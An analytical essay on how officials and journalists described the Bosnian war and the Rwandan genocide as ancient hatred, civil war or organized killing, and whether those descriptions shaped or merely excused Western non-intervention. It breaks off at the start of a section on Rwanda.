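# Describing mass killing as civil war or ancient hatred, and what the description does to the response

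## The two wars, the three descriptions and the claim about them

In Bosnia between 1992 and 1995, and in Rwanda from April to July 1994, soldiers and militias killed large numbers of civilians because of their ethnicity. Many officials and journalists abroad described the violence as the return of an ancient hatred between peoples, or as a civil war in which all sides were about equally guilty. Critics have argued ever since that these descriptions were wrong and helped keep other countries from intervening. Others think that governments had already decided not to intervene and only used the descriptions to justify that decision.

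News reports from the first days of the killing in Rwanda described it in very different ways. Reuters' *Fighting rages in Rwandan capital* (1994) reported on 8 April that "rival tribes and political groups" were battling for Kigali in a renewed civil war. On 15 April a reporter for The New York Times described Rwanda as a failed state with a "centuries-old history of tribal warfare". The day before, Toronto's Globe and Mail had printed an article by Roger Winter, the director of the US Committee for Refugees, who had known the country since 1983 and had just returned from it. Winter wrote that the violence was political and that a clique of extremists was using ethnicity in a plot to cling to power. In IPI's *Reporting genocide* (2014), a commentary for the International Press Institute, the journalist Linda Melvern compares Winter's article with the New York Times report and says that most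 American papers, including The New York Times, had turned Winter's article down.

A reader who believed the first account might have hoped for a ceasefire. The second account left little to hope for, and the third meant there were particular people someone could try to stop.

### Bosnia, 1992 to 1995

Bosnia and Herzegovina was the most ethnically mixed of the six republics in the Yugoslav federation. In 1991 about 44 percent of its people called themselves Muslims (the group now known as Bosniaks), 31 percent Serbs and 17 percent Croats. Slovenia and Croatia left the federation that summer, and Bosnia's government followed after a referendum that most Bosnian Serbs boycotted. The usual date for the start of the war is 6 April 1992, when the European Community recognised the new state.

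Three forces fought in the Bosnian war. The government's army was mostly Bosniak. The Bosnian Serb army got much of its heavy weaponry from the Yugoslav army and had the support of Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia. Bosnian Croat forces, backed by Croatia, fought first beside the government, then against it, and from March 1994 beside it again.

Almost half of the dead were killed in the first months, according to *97,000 killed in Bosnian war*, an agency report in Dawn. In those months Serb forces took two-thirds of the country by killing and expelling the people who lived there. This became known as ethnic cleansing, which means driving a group out of a territory by killing, terror and deportation. Serb forces also besieged Sarajevo, the capital, for nearly four years. In July 1995 they overran Srebrenica, an eastern town that the UN had declared a "safe area", and killed as many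 as 8,000 Bosniaks. The UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in 2001 that this was genocide, which in law means certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. The parties agreed on peace at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November 1995.

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) reports that its demographers, after twelve years of collecting data, put the total dead of the Bosnian war at 104,732. A Sarajevo research centre has published a book naming about 96,000 of them, according to the Humanitarian Law Center's *‘Bosnian Book of the Dead’ Published* (2013). The centre's director said that more than 40 percent of the victims were civilians, so fewer than 60 percent were soldiers. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Bosnia* estimates that about 80 percent of the civilian dead were Bosniaks.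 Both figures can be right, and people can cite the share of soldiers to call this a civil war or the share of Bosniaks among the civilians to call it a campaign against one people.

### Rwanda, 1990 to 1994

Rwanda had a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority of roughly a tenth of the population. A Tutsi elite had governed under Belgian rule, until a revolution that began in 1959 put Hutu politicians in power and drove a great many Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel army made up mostly of these exiles and their children, invaded from Uganda. The war that followed formally ended with the accords signed at Arusha in Tanzania on 4 August 1993. The government and the rebels were to share power in a transitional government and merge their armies, and a neutral force was to oversee the process.

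That force was the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda, UNAMIR. The independent inquiry that the United Nations (1999) later commissioned described how plans for the mission were scaled back before it deployed. The two Rwandan parties jointly asked for 4,260 soldiers, but the Secretary-General proposed 2,548. When the Security Council created the mission in October 1993, it removed the proposed task of helping to recover weapons.

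On 6 April 1994 attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Within hours the Presidential Guard had set up roadblocks in Kigali and begun to kill opposition politicians. Soldiers murdered the prime minister, herself a Hutu, and ten Belgian peacekeepers guarding her. Army units, party militias and many ordinary citizens then killed Tutsi across the country, in their homes and in the churches and hospitals where they had fled. The RPF went back to war. On 21 April the Security Council voted to cut UNAMIR to 270 soldiers. The genocide ended after about 100 days, when the RPF had beaten the government's army. The RPF installed its own government on 19 July.

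Nobody has a full list of the dead, so scholars estimate how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda on the eve of the genocide and subtract the number who survived. They disagree about both figures. The 1991 census put Tutsi at 8.4 percent of Rwandans. Local officials, to whom a Tutsi family could less easily pass itself off as Hutu, had put the share at 10.6 percent in 1987. Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, applies the higher share to the census total and gets 754,713 Tutsi in 1991. Growth of 2.5 percent a year would have brought that to about 812,000 by July 1994. Subtracting 150,000 to 250,000 survivors leaves 562,000 to 662,000 dead. The same calculation with the census share and 150,000 survivors gives 493,000. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, also checked the census against local records and arrives at 491,000 to 522,000.

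Larger totals are also cited. The UN inquiry wrote of approximately 800,000 people killed, including moderate Hutu, and the Rwandan government counted 1,074,017, nearly 94 percent of them Tutsi. The government's figure implies that more Tutsi died than Verpoorten thinks lived in the country. Scholarly work supports a range of half a million to two-thirds of a million Tutsi dead. McDoom points out that people fight over these numbers because the numbers seem to settle who was the victim and who was the aggressor, so the death toll is itself part of the argument over description.

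### What each description contains

Scholars of communication call a description of this kind a frame. Most of them use the definition that the political scientist Robert Entman gives in *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, judged them to be aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and a reader who has met the frame before will fill in the rest.

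The table fills in the four parts for the descriptions of Bosnia and Rwanda.

| | Ancient-hatreds frame | Civil-war frame | Organized-killing frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A very old enmity between peoples has broken out again | Two or more armed sides are fighting each other | Leaders are sending soldiers and militias against civilians of a chosen group |
| Cause | Hatred that each generation hands to the next | A contest for power or territory | A decision by leaders who want to keep power or gain land |
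| Moral judgment | Everyone is guilty, or no one is | The sides share the blame | The organizers are guilty and the civilians are not |
| Remedy | Evacuate foreigners, send relief, wait for it to burn out | Stay neutral, mediate, police a ceasefire | Stop or deter the organizers, protect their targets, prosecute |

Writers on the subject often treat the first two descriptions, civil war and ancient hatred, as one. Hammond, in *When Frames Collide*, a critical review of research on the Bosnian coverage, combines them in a single "ethnic war" frame and sets it against "genocide". But the two have different implications for what outsiders should do. A civil war has parties that can sign an agreement. UNAMIR was a response to that kind of war, a force to help two armies keep an agreement, and it made sense as long as the problem was the quarrel between the armies. An ancient hatred has no one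 to negotiate with. Both frames involve moral equalization, the treatment of all parties as equally guilty whatever the evidence on who did what.

Each frame suggests the remedy in the bottom row, but a person can accept the frame and reject the remedy. Someone who believes in the ancient hatred could still want a large army to stand between the two peoples for a generation, and someone who is sure that a genocide is under way could think that no rescue would arrive in time.

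Entman stresses that much of a frame's effect comes from what it leaves out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rwanda Engulfed in Week Of Ethnic Warfare*, from the same April week, reports that "Six days of ethnic warfare has killed an estimated 20,000 people". That sentence could pass a fact-check, but it makes warfare the killer, so readers would not learn from it that one side's soldiers and militias were going from house to house.

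### Why the descriptions are not opposites

More than one of the three frames can be true at once. In Rwanda, a civil war and a genocide took place at the same time. The government's army and the RPF fought over Kigali while militias massacred Tutsi in the south and west, often far from any front. McDoom counts several other kinds of violence during the hundred days of the genocide: the assassination of moderate politicians, revenge killings of Hutu civilians by the RPF, private score-settling, and the deaths of soldiers on both sides. Verpoorten guesses, with a very wide margin of error, that about 542,000 Hutu died during the 1990s from violence or from disease and the other hardships of war and flight.

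The war and the genocide were also connected. Human Rights Watch, in a passage reprinted in Global Issues' *Media, Propaganda and Rwanda*, argued that when the RPF was gaining on the battlefield and at the negotiating table, Rwanda's rulers turned to extermination because they believed it would help them win. If that is right, no one can explain the timing of the genocide without the civil war.

Reporters at the time mixed these descriptions. The Reuters dispatch that opened with rival tribes and civil war went on to cite residents who said soldiers were searching houses for Tutsi RPF sympathisers and their Hutu allies. *The Massacres in Rwanda*, a New York Times article of 21 April, described "tribal hatred" feeding the fighting in one sentence and politically motivated killing by Hutu hard-liners in the next. Time's *Why the Killing Fields of Rwanda* referred within a few lines to a civil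 war between the Hutu and the Tutsi and a "long litany of tribal massacres", and included Bosnia as a similar case. In June 1994, a writer for Cultural Survival, an organisation that defends indigenous peoples, compared Rwanda's death toll with that of "the Bosnian civil war", then insisted that Rwanda's agonies were "not those of civil war" but of organized carnage.

The words "civil war" were accurate for part of what was happening in both countries, so an official who used them was not necessarily lying. The important question is whether a speaker treated civil war as the whole story, which implied that both sides shared the blame and that the remedy should be neutral. Such framing is harder to count than uses of the words.

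### The claim, and the rival to it

The claim that the descriptions did harm has four steps. An official or a voter hears that the killing is an ancient feud or a fight between guilty sides. That person concludes that outsiders cannot end it, or that no one in it especially deserves their help. Acting then seems less worthwhile than it otherwise would, and the government stays out.

Suppose a government acts when p × B is greater than C, where p is the chance that action would stop much of the killing, B is the value of stopping it, and C is the expected loss of soldiers' lives, money and political standing. Describing the killing as ancient hatred lowers p. Describing both sides as guilty lowers B, since there seems to be less merit in rescuing one set of killers from another. Describing the killing as organized raises both, because force or threats might stop the people who planned it,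 and the victims have done nothing wrong. In an invented example where B is 100 and C is 30, an official who puts p at 0.6 will want to act, but one whose estimate has fallen to 0.2 after a briefing on Balkan history will not. If C is 80, neither will want to act, so the briefing doesn't affect the decision.

Critics of the coverage have mostly assumed that Bosnia and Rwanda were cases of the first sort. Gregory Kent, who wrote a book on British reporting of Bosnia that Hammond discusses at length, held that using the word "genocide" in the news could have greatly influenced policy, because it would have placed legal duties on Western states. Melvern argues similarly that the press inferred nothing could be done in Rwanda, no outcry followed, and the members of the Security Council felt little pressure. Both arguments concern the public, but a description can also affect policy directly through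 officials. According to *The Case of Rwanda*, the UN's special representative reported a resurgence of "tribal warfare" and concluded that the UN should therefore not be involved.

The rival view, the rationalization hypothesis, is that governments first decided to stay out, for reasons of cost and interest, and then chose the description that made staying out look sensible. Allan Little, who covered Bosnia for the BBC, is usually read as supporting the view that the description shaped the decision, but the words Hammond quotes fit the rationalization hypothesis at least as well. Little called the tale of Balkan tribes "a lie that Western governments at that time liked". They may well have liked it because they had already decided to stay out.

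Hammond goes further and denies that news frames cause foreign policy at all. The evidence is Darfur, in Sudan, where American leaders declared a genocide in 2004 and sent no army. Hammond, like the Africa scholar Alex de Waal, argues that campaigners in that case already wanted intervention and pressed for the genocide label for that reason. This is good reason to doubt that the right word is enough to bring troops, but weaker reason to think that the wrong word does no damage. A wrong description might be one of several obstacles to intervention, and the others would remain after it was corrected.

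Some of the evidence cited for the rival view is also consistent with the claim. The UN inquiry blamed a persistent lack of political will among member states, and the writer Samantha Power, in the Los Angeles Times' *Remember the Blood Frenzy of Rwanda*, observed that American leaders do not fear political consequences for standing by during a genocide. Both may be right, but the claim is meant to explain that lack of will. Perhaps leaders faced no consequences because voters had heard that the killing was all tribal.

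Better tests use evidence on which the two views predict different things. If officials wrote to each other about an organized campaign while they told the public about a feud, then belief in the feud cannot be what held them back. Timing also helps, since a decision made before the description was adopted cannot have resulted from it. A government that sincerely believed in a feud ought to reconsider once it learns of a plan, whereas one that simply wanted to stay out will find a new reason. The New York Times' *Cold Choices in Rwanda* (1994), an editorial of 23 April, somewhat resembles the second case. It called the killing "what looks very much like genocide" but lamented that the world had few ways of responding effectively. An editorial board commands no troops, so the example shows only that people can describe the killing correctly and still conclude that little can be done.

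Survey experiments can test the middle of the chain by describing the same events in different words to people who have no policy to defend, but they cannot show what influenced a cabinet's decisions. Comparisons between cases come closer to showing that, though wars differ in many ways besides how people described them.

The answer may also differ between governments. Human Rights Watch found that before the genocide the United States and France were well informed about Rwanda, while other members of the Security Council had no independent sources there and misjudged how grave the situation was. A misleading description could have deceived those other members while merely being convenient for the United States and France. Descriptions still have an effect under the rationalization hypothesis. Officials need an excuse only when someone would otherwise object, and a successful excuse changes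 that person's mind. A government might know that the ancient-hatreds story is misleading and still be able to do nothing because the story has quieted objections.

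## What governments knew and said about Bosnia, 1992 to early 1995

### The Bush administration

Eighteen months before the war in Bosnia began, the American intelligence agencies predicted in a secret joint estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Yugoslavia Transformed* (1990), that the Yugoslav federal state would stop functioning within one year and dissolve within two. They wrongly thought a full-scale war between the republics was unlikely, but they expected Serbs to foment uprisings among the Serb minorities in Croatia and Bosnia. They thought the quarrel between Serbs and Croats could most easily turn into large-scale communal violence in Bosnia.

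A reader could have found any of the three descriptions in this document. The analysts wrote of "historically antagonistic religious and cultural identifications", warned of civil war, and noted that the press Milošević controlled was fanning Serbian nationalism. They also predicted that the violence would be "intractable and bitter" and that the United States could do little to hold the country together.

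The warning had no apparent effect on policy. For *Unheeded Warning of War*, a study for the CIA, Treverton and Miles (2015) asked officials of the time why. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait, and communist governments were collapsing across Eastern Europe. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, knew Yugoslavia well and perhaps did not want to hear that it was finished. The estimate also proposed nothing that anyone could do. One official recalled that the attitude at cabinet level was "we don't want any of this right now". These officials were recalling events long afterwards, but their accounts suggest that the government wanted to stay out before there was any killing in Bosnia to describe.

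In the autumn of 1991 Serb-led forces bombarded the Croatian cities of Vukovar and Dubrovnik. Hedges, Cary and colleagues, who interviewed more than fifty officials and diplomats for U.S. News, report that NATO's commander urged air strikes but its ministers refused. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that only a massive deployment of ground troops would be certain to end the war. James Baker, the secretary of state, had told the leaders of Yugoslavia's republics that a break-up would bring "the damnedest civil war you've ever seen", but he offered them few incentives to stay together and made no threats.

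When the war reached Bosnia in April 1992, the State Department publicly blamed Serbia and the Yugoslav army. In May, after a mortar shell killed people queueing for bread in Sarajevo, President George Bush supported economic sanctions against Serbia. The decision to punish only one side suggests that his administration did not believe all sides were equally guilty.

The language became more even-handed once pressure to act grew. In early August, as reports of Serb-run detention camps spread, a State Department spokesman said the department had similar reports. The next day a senior official told Congress the department could not confirm them. Within days, television broadcast pictures of starving prisoners. George Kenney, who was running the department's Yugoslav desk, resigned that month in protest at US policy.

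Seven weeks after the pictures, Eagleburger, by then acting secretary of state, said that outsiders could do nothing "until the Bosnians, Serbs and Croats decide to stop killing each other". The journalist Danner, in *Clinton, The UN, and the Bosnia Disaster*, calls this statement almost criminally inaccurate and argues that Eagleburger must have known it was. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, told CNN that the Balkans had been "a hotbed of conflict for centuries", according to Tropics of Meta's *Collapsing Pluralism*, a history of the war that draws on journalists' papers.

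Danner's charge is easy to check because the evidence was public. In October 1992 the State Department sent the UN its second report on atrocities in Bosnia. The Los Angeles Times' *New Study Cites Thousands of Bosnia Atrocities* said the report blamed Serb forces for most of the atrocities and included some complaints against Muslims and Croats. So the department was compiling evidence mainly against Serb forces while its head spoke of three peoples killing each other.

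Eagleburger changed how he described the war before he left office. In December the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel visited him and argued that America could no longer be silent. Four days later, in Geneva, Eagleburger called for a "second Nuremberg" to try the worst of the Bosnian Serb leaders. He later told Hedges and colleagues that the government should have spoken up much sooner, and added, "I also knew it wasn't going to produce anything." He is among the clearest examples on record of an official who stopped describing the war as a civil war but still did not expect the policy to change.

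### Clinton's promises and the "problem from hell"

Bill Clinton had campaigned on the other description. In late July 1992 his campaign called for air strikes against anyone who attacked relief agencies, and in August he suggested lifting the arms embargo so that the Bosnian government could defend itself. Bush's spokesman called this reckless. John Fox, an official on the State Department's planning staff, told Danner that Clinton was "stealing our lines." Junior officials had been sending their superiors the same proposals for months.

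The new president's senior advisers, known as the Principals Committee, first met on Bosnia on 28 January 1993. Daniel Wagner, who headed the CIA's task force on the Balkans, attended and brought a map of the known detention camps. In *Bosnia, Intelligence, and the Clinton Presidency* (2013), a CIA booklet issued with more than 300 declassified documents, Wagner describes two questions that the advisers needed help with. The first was whether the war came from centuries of communal hatred or from propaganda and political opportunism, and the task force answered that it came from both. The second was whether the Muslims were the injured party or all sides shared varying degrees of guilt, and the task force answered that all sides did.

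Each answer is defensible but leaves out the proportions. An official who hears that guilt is shared in varying degrees still needs to know whether one side has committed half of the crimes or nine-tenths. The CIA later estimated the share, but the advisers of early 1993 seem to have started with an account that allowed anyone to say "all sides" without simply lying.

At the second meeting Powell presented the military options. The staff had prepared light, medium and heavy versions, but to save time Powell showed only the heavy one, which had targets in Serbia and the Serb-held parts of Bosnia. Someone asked how many civilians would die, and the answer appalled those present. The briefing led them to expect more harm from acting, but it did not change their view of who was guilty.

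On 10 February Warren Christopher, the new secretary of state, announced the results of the policy review. He asked whether a state could deal with its minorities "by eradicating them to achieve ethnic purity" and said that America's answer must be no. But the plan did not include air strikes or end the embargo, and it ruled out American ground troops unless all the parties first agreed to peace. Fox said that those who wanted to act got the rhetoric and "the people who didn't want to do anything got the policy".

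The rhetoric changed next. In late March Christopher said that the hatred between the three groups was "almost unbelievable" and "centuries old", and called it "a problem from hell". Tropics of Meta quotes another version, in which he said that the United States had no means of making the people of the region like each other. Stopping an army from expelling civilians does not require making them like each other, so the ancient-hatreds description had replaced a task that force might accomplish with one that it plainly could not.

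Within weeks of Christopher calling the hatred centuries old, the administration was moving towards force, as Serb forces closed in on Srebrenica and television showed the results. Brookings' *The Problem from Hell*, a chapter on Clinton's Bosnia policy, records that Christopher was among those who favoured lifting the embargo, with limited air strikes to hold off the Serbs while the Bosnians armed. Clinton adopted the plan, known as "lift and strike", on 1 May after a five-hour meeting. The decision to stay out therefore did not follow from Christopher's description of the hatred.

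Christopher then flew to Europe to seek the allies' support for lift and strike, with instructions to consult them rather than insist. He told the British government "I am here in a listening mode", described the plan as the least bad of several poor options, and conceded that it would not change the course of the war. The British and French, who had troops in Bosnia and had repeatedly rejected such proposals, did not think the Americans were serious. Their doubts had some basis, since one senior policymaker later explained the strategy behind lift and strike as "Let's not make it our quagmire."

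By mid-May the plan was effectively dead. On 18 May a member of Congress asked Christopher why the government did not condemn Serb atrocities in the strongest moral terms. According to *Hard Facts in the Balkans*, a 1995 Christian Science Monitor editorial, Christopher replied that Bosnia was different from the Holocaust because there were atrocities on all sides, and said, "I never heard of any genocide by the Jews against the German people."

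In February, with a review just finished and voters expecting action, Christopher described organized killing. In March he spoke of ancient hatred. A plan to use force against the Serbs followed in April and early May, and after it failed he described the sides as morally equal. The March remark fits the claim that descriptions do little to restrain governments, since a more forceful policy followed it. The May remark fits the rationalization hypothesis well, because the administration had already decided against lift and strike when he made it.

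Many in the State Department read the same cables as their superiors but did not accept the new language. In April 1993 a group of its Balkan specialists had written to Christopher asking for military intervention, and the letter leaked. In August three more officials who had worked on Bosnia resigned: Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker.

### Did a book change the president's mind?

The best-known story about the influence of the ancient-hatreds frame concerns *Balkan Ghosts*, a travel book by the American journalist Robert Kaplan that describes the region's history of ethnic violence. Elizabeth Drew tells the story in her 1994 account of Clinton's first years in office, and Brookings retells it. While Christopher was in Europe, Clinton drew Powell and Les Aspin, the secretary of defense, aside at the White House and told them about the book. Aspin concluded that the president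 was "going south on lift and strike" and telephoned colleagues to warn them that Clinton was not committed to the policy.

The story establishes only that Clinton was reading the book and talked about it at an awkward moment. Aspin inferred that the book had changed the president's mind. He may well have been right that Clinton was wavering, but he was also the one senior adviser who had not supported lift and strike.

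Kaplan has never been comfortable with the credit. In the Washington Examiner's *After ‘Balkan Ghosts’*, he points out that the manuscript was complete in January 1991, before the wars began, and that none of its nineteen chapters is about Bosnia. He had argued publicly for lift and strike since the first half of 1993, and suspected that Clinton was "casting around for any excuse not to act". In a 2001 Salon profile, *Robert Kaplan*, he said that later editions had a blunter preface warning readers that it was only a travel book. Kaplan has a reputation to protect, but his advocacy of air strikes was public, and it shows that someone can hold a very dark view of relations between the Balkan peoples and still want to intervene.

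Much else changed in those weeks. As Christopher landed in London, the Bosnian Serbs announced that they would sign the proposed peace plan, which gave the allies an excuse to wait. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, whom Clinton badly wanted to support, warned privately against military action while talks continued. On 3 May the historian Arthur Schlesinger argued in the Wall Street Journal that intervention could wreck Clinton's domestic programme as Vietnam had wrecked Lyndon Johnson's. Christopher came home and reported that only "the raw power approach" would move the Europeans. According to Brookings, nobody spoke up for that approach, not even the keenest supporters of air strikes.

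Clinton's behaviour that summer fits the story even less well. In July, at a summit in Tokyo, the president saw new pictures from Sarajevo and asked for every military option, including American ground troops. He would not have asked for that if *Balkan Ghosts* had persuaded him that outsiders were helpless. He was told that relieving the city would take about 70,000 soldiers, and few of his advisers thought Congress or the public would agree. The book may have given Clinton words for doubts he already had, but it probably did little more.

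### Britain and the arms embargo

The Security Council imposed the arms embargo on all of Yugoslavia in September 1991, during the war in Croatia and before Bosnia was a state. It was not designed for Bosnia, so the civil-war frame cannot explain why it began, but the frame helps to explain why governments kept it. Fewer weapons should mean less fighting between two armed sides, but when one side already has tanks and artillery and is using them to expel civilians, an embargo mostly disarms the people under attack. Eagleburger said the aim had only been to stop anyone from bringing in more weapons. As Danner observes, the effect on the Bosnian government was quite foreseeable, since the Serbs could draw on the Yugoslav army's stocks.

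Some officials did foresee it. The Pentagon's policy planning office quietly urged an end to the embargo in 1992, but Bush deferred to European objections. Eagleburger raised the idea with the Europeans after Bush lost the election, and later admitted to Hedges and colleagues, "I didn't try very hard."

Britain was among the embargo's firmest defenders. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, argued that lifting it would only create a "level killing field". More weapons might mean more deaths whoever started the war, so the argument does not depend on who was guilty. But the phrase makes a government's defence of its towns sound like the same thing as besieging them.

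John Major, the prime minister, went further in June 1993 and told Parliament that the main cause of the war was the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose discipline had held down Yugoslavia's ancient hatreds. But Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow in 1948. The American estimate of 1990 made a better argument, that fear of a Soviet invasion had kept the republics together and that its disappearance made it safe to resume old quarrels. That argument concerned politicians' incentives rather than the suppressed hatreds Major described. Early in 1993, a French diplomat had put Major's idea more crudely to an American columnist: "They need to fight. They want to fight."

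According to Clinton's memoirs, which the CIA booklet reprints, the British and French objected in March 1993 that lifting the embargo would prolong the war and endanger their soldiers. Clinton also suspected that some European leaders did not want a Muslim-led state in the Balkans. He had a motive to shift blame onto the allies, so his suspicion needs other support. If it is right, talk of civil war concealed a preference about the outcome as well as a fear of the risks.

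British resistance to force was not absolute either. In July 1993 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, flew to Europe with a new plan for air strikes and told the allies that the president had decided. Brookings reports that the British liked it. On 2 August NATO agreed to threaten air strikes, but the British insisted at the last minute that the UN should have a say, which gave each organisation a veto over any strike. The allies' objections in May had been real, but they depended partly on how firmly the Americans spoke.

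### Neutral between "the parties"

Governments that saw the war in Bosnia as a civil war used all the obvious tools for one: an embargo on every side, impartial peacekeepers, and mediators who sought terms that everyone could sign. By February 1993 nearly 9,000 UN troops were protecting relief supplies, but they had no mandate to defeat anyone, and their convoys needed permission from the forces besieging the towns.

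The writer David Rieff, whom Danner quotes at length, describes how this affected the UN's language. Bosnia's government was a member of the UN and the Bosnian Serb republic was an unrecognised rebellion, but UN officials felt obliged to treat them alike, as "the parties" or "the warring factions". Rieff argues that such neutrality ends up helping whoever is winning. A side that has taken the land it wants is ready to stop, while one that has lost its land wants to fight on. Mediators who only want a signed agreement will therefore find the winners reasonable and the losers obstructive, even if they have no sympathy for the winners' cause.

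The peace plans give this some support, though less than one would expect from Rieff's account. The plan that Cyrus Vance and David Owen drew up for the UN and the European Community divided Bosnia into ten provinces and gave the Serbs 43 percent of the land. The Serbs held about 70 percent, so they would have had to give up more than a third of it, and they rejected the plan. In 1994 the major powers proposed a plan that offered them 49 percent. Holding out had gotten the Serbs a somewhat better offer, but neither plan let them keep all the land they had taken.

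UN officials, like American ones, sometimes knew more than their colleagues said. In early March 1993, amateur radio operators in eastern Bosnia reported mass killings as Serb forces advanced on Srebrenica. Sadako Ogata, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees, wrote to the Secretary-General that if even a tenth of the reports were true, "we are witnessing a massacre". General Philippe Morillon, the UN commander in Bosnia, visited the area and told reporters that there was no trace of massacres and that Srebrenica was in no danger. Within hours, a World Health Organization doctor who had walked into the town reported by radio that twenty to thirty refugees were dying there every day. Morillon then went to Srebrenica himself. In April a Security Council mission described the siege as a slow-motion process of genocide. By then the Council had declared the town a safe area, but there were still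 few peacekeepers, and they remained neutral.

In November 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a report on the fall of Srebrenica. He concluded that the embargo, the relief effort and the peacekeeping force had been poor substitutes for decisive action, and that the UN had applied the rules of peacekeeping where there was no peace to keep. He criticised an ideology of impartiality that persisted even in the face of attempted genocide, and judged that negotiations with the Serb leaders had at times amounted to appeasement. He also blamed the member states, which had chosen these measures and withheld the troops for stronger ones. The report is strong evidence that neutrality did harm in Bosnia, but weaker evidence that a mistaken description of the war led to it, since governments unwilling to fight would have found a neutral mission attractive whatever they believed.

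### The case for staying out

The officials who resisted intervention had serious arguments, and several of them owed nothing to ancient hatred.

Arming the Bosnians would have taken time, and the Serbs might have attacked in force before the weapons arrived. The weapons also needed a route in, and Pentagon planners estimated that opening a road from the coast to Sarajevo would take more than 100,000 troops. Powell and NATO's commander doubted that bombing alone would work, and the commander expected to run out of useful targets after the first attacks. In 1992 the Bush White House had considered bombing the guns around Sarajevo but feared that Serb infantry would respond by overrunning the city, or at least that the relief flights would stop. A Bush aide described the choice to Hedges and colleagues as giving up the ability to feed people for the possibility of destroying some artillery.

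The allied soldiers in Bosnia were also a real constraint. They were lightly armed and scattered, and the Serbs could have retaliated against them for any air strike. America had no troops there, and Clinton refused to send any into what he called "a shooting gallery", so America was asking Britain and France to bear the danger of an American policy.

‘We Don’t Have a Dog in the Fight’ (2022), a chapter in a book on American foreign policy, argues that Powell's determination to avoid a quagmire prevailed under both George H. W. Bush and Clinton, and that Clinton set aside an early impulse to act and followed Powell.

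The talk of crimes on all sides also had a basis in fact. In Srebrenica, Naser Orić's Bosniak fighters raided the surrounding Serb villages, followed by crowds of starving refugees. On 7 January 1993, Orthodox Christmas, they overran Kravica and killed about thirty Serbs. After an earlier raid, refugees had shot the Serb wounded and mutilated the dead. In Sarajevo, gangs on the government side murdered Serb residents and threw the bodies into a ravine. Danner also shows that Bosnian leaders used the misery of the besieged towns to press for Western intervention. In February 1993 they refused further aid for Sarajevo until convoys reached Srebrenica. By the time Christopher spoke of all three groups, Croats and Bosniaks were fighting their own war in central Bosnia.

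After retiring, Powell asked whether the West should have intervened "as one of the belligerents to put down all other belligerents". That was a fair question for a soldier deciding whom to fight in parts of Bosnia in 1993, but a poor summary of the war as a whole.

The weakness of the case lies less in the arguments than in how officials used them. A president could have said, honestly but very uncomfortably, that Serb forces were driving out and killing hundreds of thousands of people, and that more Americans would die stopping them than the country was willing to accept. Samantha Power, who interviewed more than 300 Americans for *A Problem from Hell*, her history of the country's responses to genocide, argues that officials "spin themselves (as well as the American public)" into seeing such violence as two-sided and inevitable. If she is right, people who have reasons not to act come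 to believe the description that makes inaction bearable, and their minds become harder to change. The description is then neither simply a sincere belief nor simply a cynical excuse.

### The CIA's count

The administration's language hardened again in February 1994, after a shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market and NATO threatened to bomb the Serb guns around the city, but it softened within months. According to Power, Clinton's team moved from the language of genocide to "tragedy" and "civil war", which lowered public expectations of what America could do. In November, when Serb forces attacked the safe area of Bihać, Britain and France threatened to withdraw their troops if the Americans insisted on large-scale bombing. The administration gave way and accepted the partition of Bosnia as a fact.

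*Bosnia: Serb Ethnic Cleansing*, a secret CIA research paper completed in December 1994, judged that Serb forces had caused at least 90 percent of the destruction, displacement and loss of life associated with ethnic cleansing. Of some 1,730,000 non-Serbs who had lived in the territory that Bosnian Serbs now held, about 165,700 remained. Refugees from towns far apart gave nearly the same account: Serb forces disarmed the non-Serbs, took over the town hall, and rounded up prominent Muslims, often from lists. Many of these takeovers happened almost simultaneously in the spring of 1992. The similar methods and timing are inconsistent with a spontaneous outbreak of old hatred.

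The analysts also described Croat expulsions of Muslims from western Mostar and a notorious detention site that the Bosnian army still ran. But they found no evidence that Croat or Muslim leaders had planned large-scale ethnic cleansing, and called the Serb campaign "unrivaled in scale, intensity, and ferocity". Human Rights Watch (1995) likewise attributed the overwhelming majority of the previous year's abuses to Bosnian Serbs. Wagner's task force had been correct in 1993 that every side shared some guilt, but these later findings showed how unequally it was shared.

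The public learned of the 90 percent figure in March 1995, when *All Sides Guilty?* (Cohen, 1995), a New York Times report, described a leaked CIA assessment with the same finding. The assessment was believed to be the most comprehensive the United States had made, and was probably the December paper or something based on it. The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the war was a one-sided land grab and "no civil war", and that the campaign could not have happened without orders from Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb leadership in Pale.

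That was more than the CIA had established. Its figure covered ethnic cleansing, not every crime or death in the war, and a campaign against civilians could take place inside a civil war. In the December paper, the analysts wrote that they lacked conclusive evidence that the most senior leaders had directed the campaign, and they dismissed as spurious some documents that purported to prove Belgrade's role. But they thought the pattern strongly suggested a "carefully veiled role" for Pale and perhaps for Belgrade.

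The editorial warned that the report might change nothing, because London, Paris and Washington were so committed to Milošević as a peacemaker. Western governments did not begin their decisive bombing until the end of August, after Srebrenica had fallen and another shell had hit a Sarajevo market.

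## What governments and the UN knew and said about Rwanda, April to July 1994

The Security Council made its main decision on Rwanda in fifteen days, whereas Western governments argued about Bosnia for more than three years before they began sustained bombing. President Habyarimana's plane crashed on 6 April 1994, and on 21 April the Council voted to withdraw most of the UN's soldiers. Many of the cables from those two weeks are now public, and they show how the description of the killing changed between Kigali, UN headquarters in New York and the fifteen countries on the Council.

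### What Kigali reported and what the Council heard

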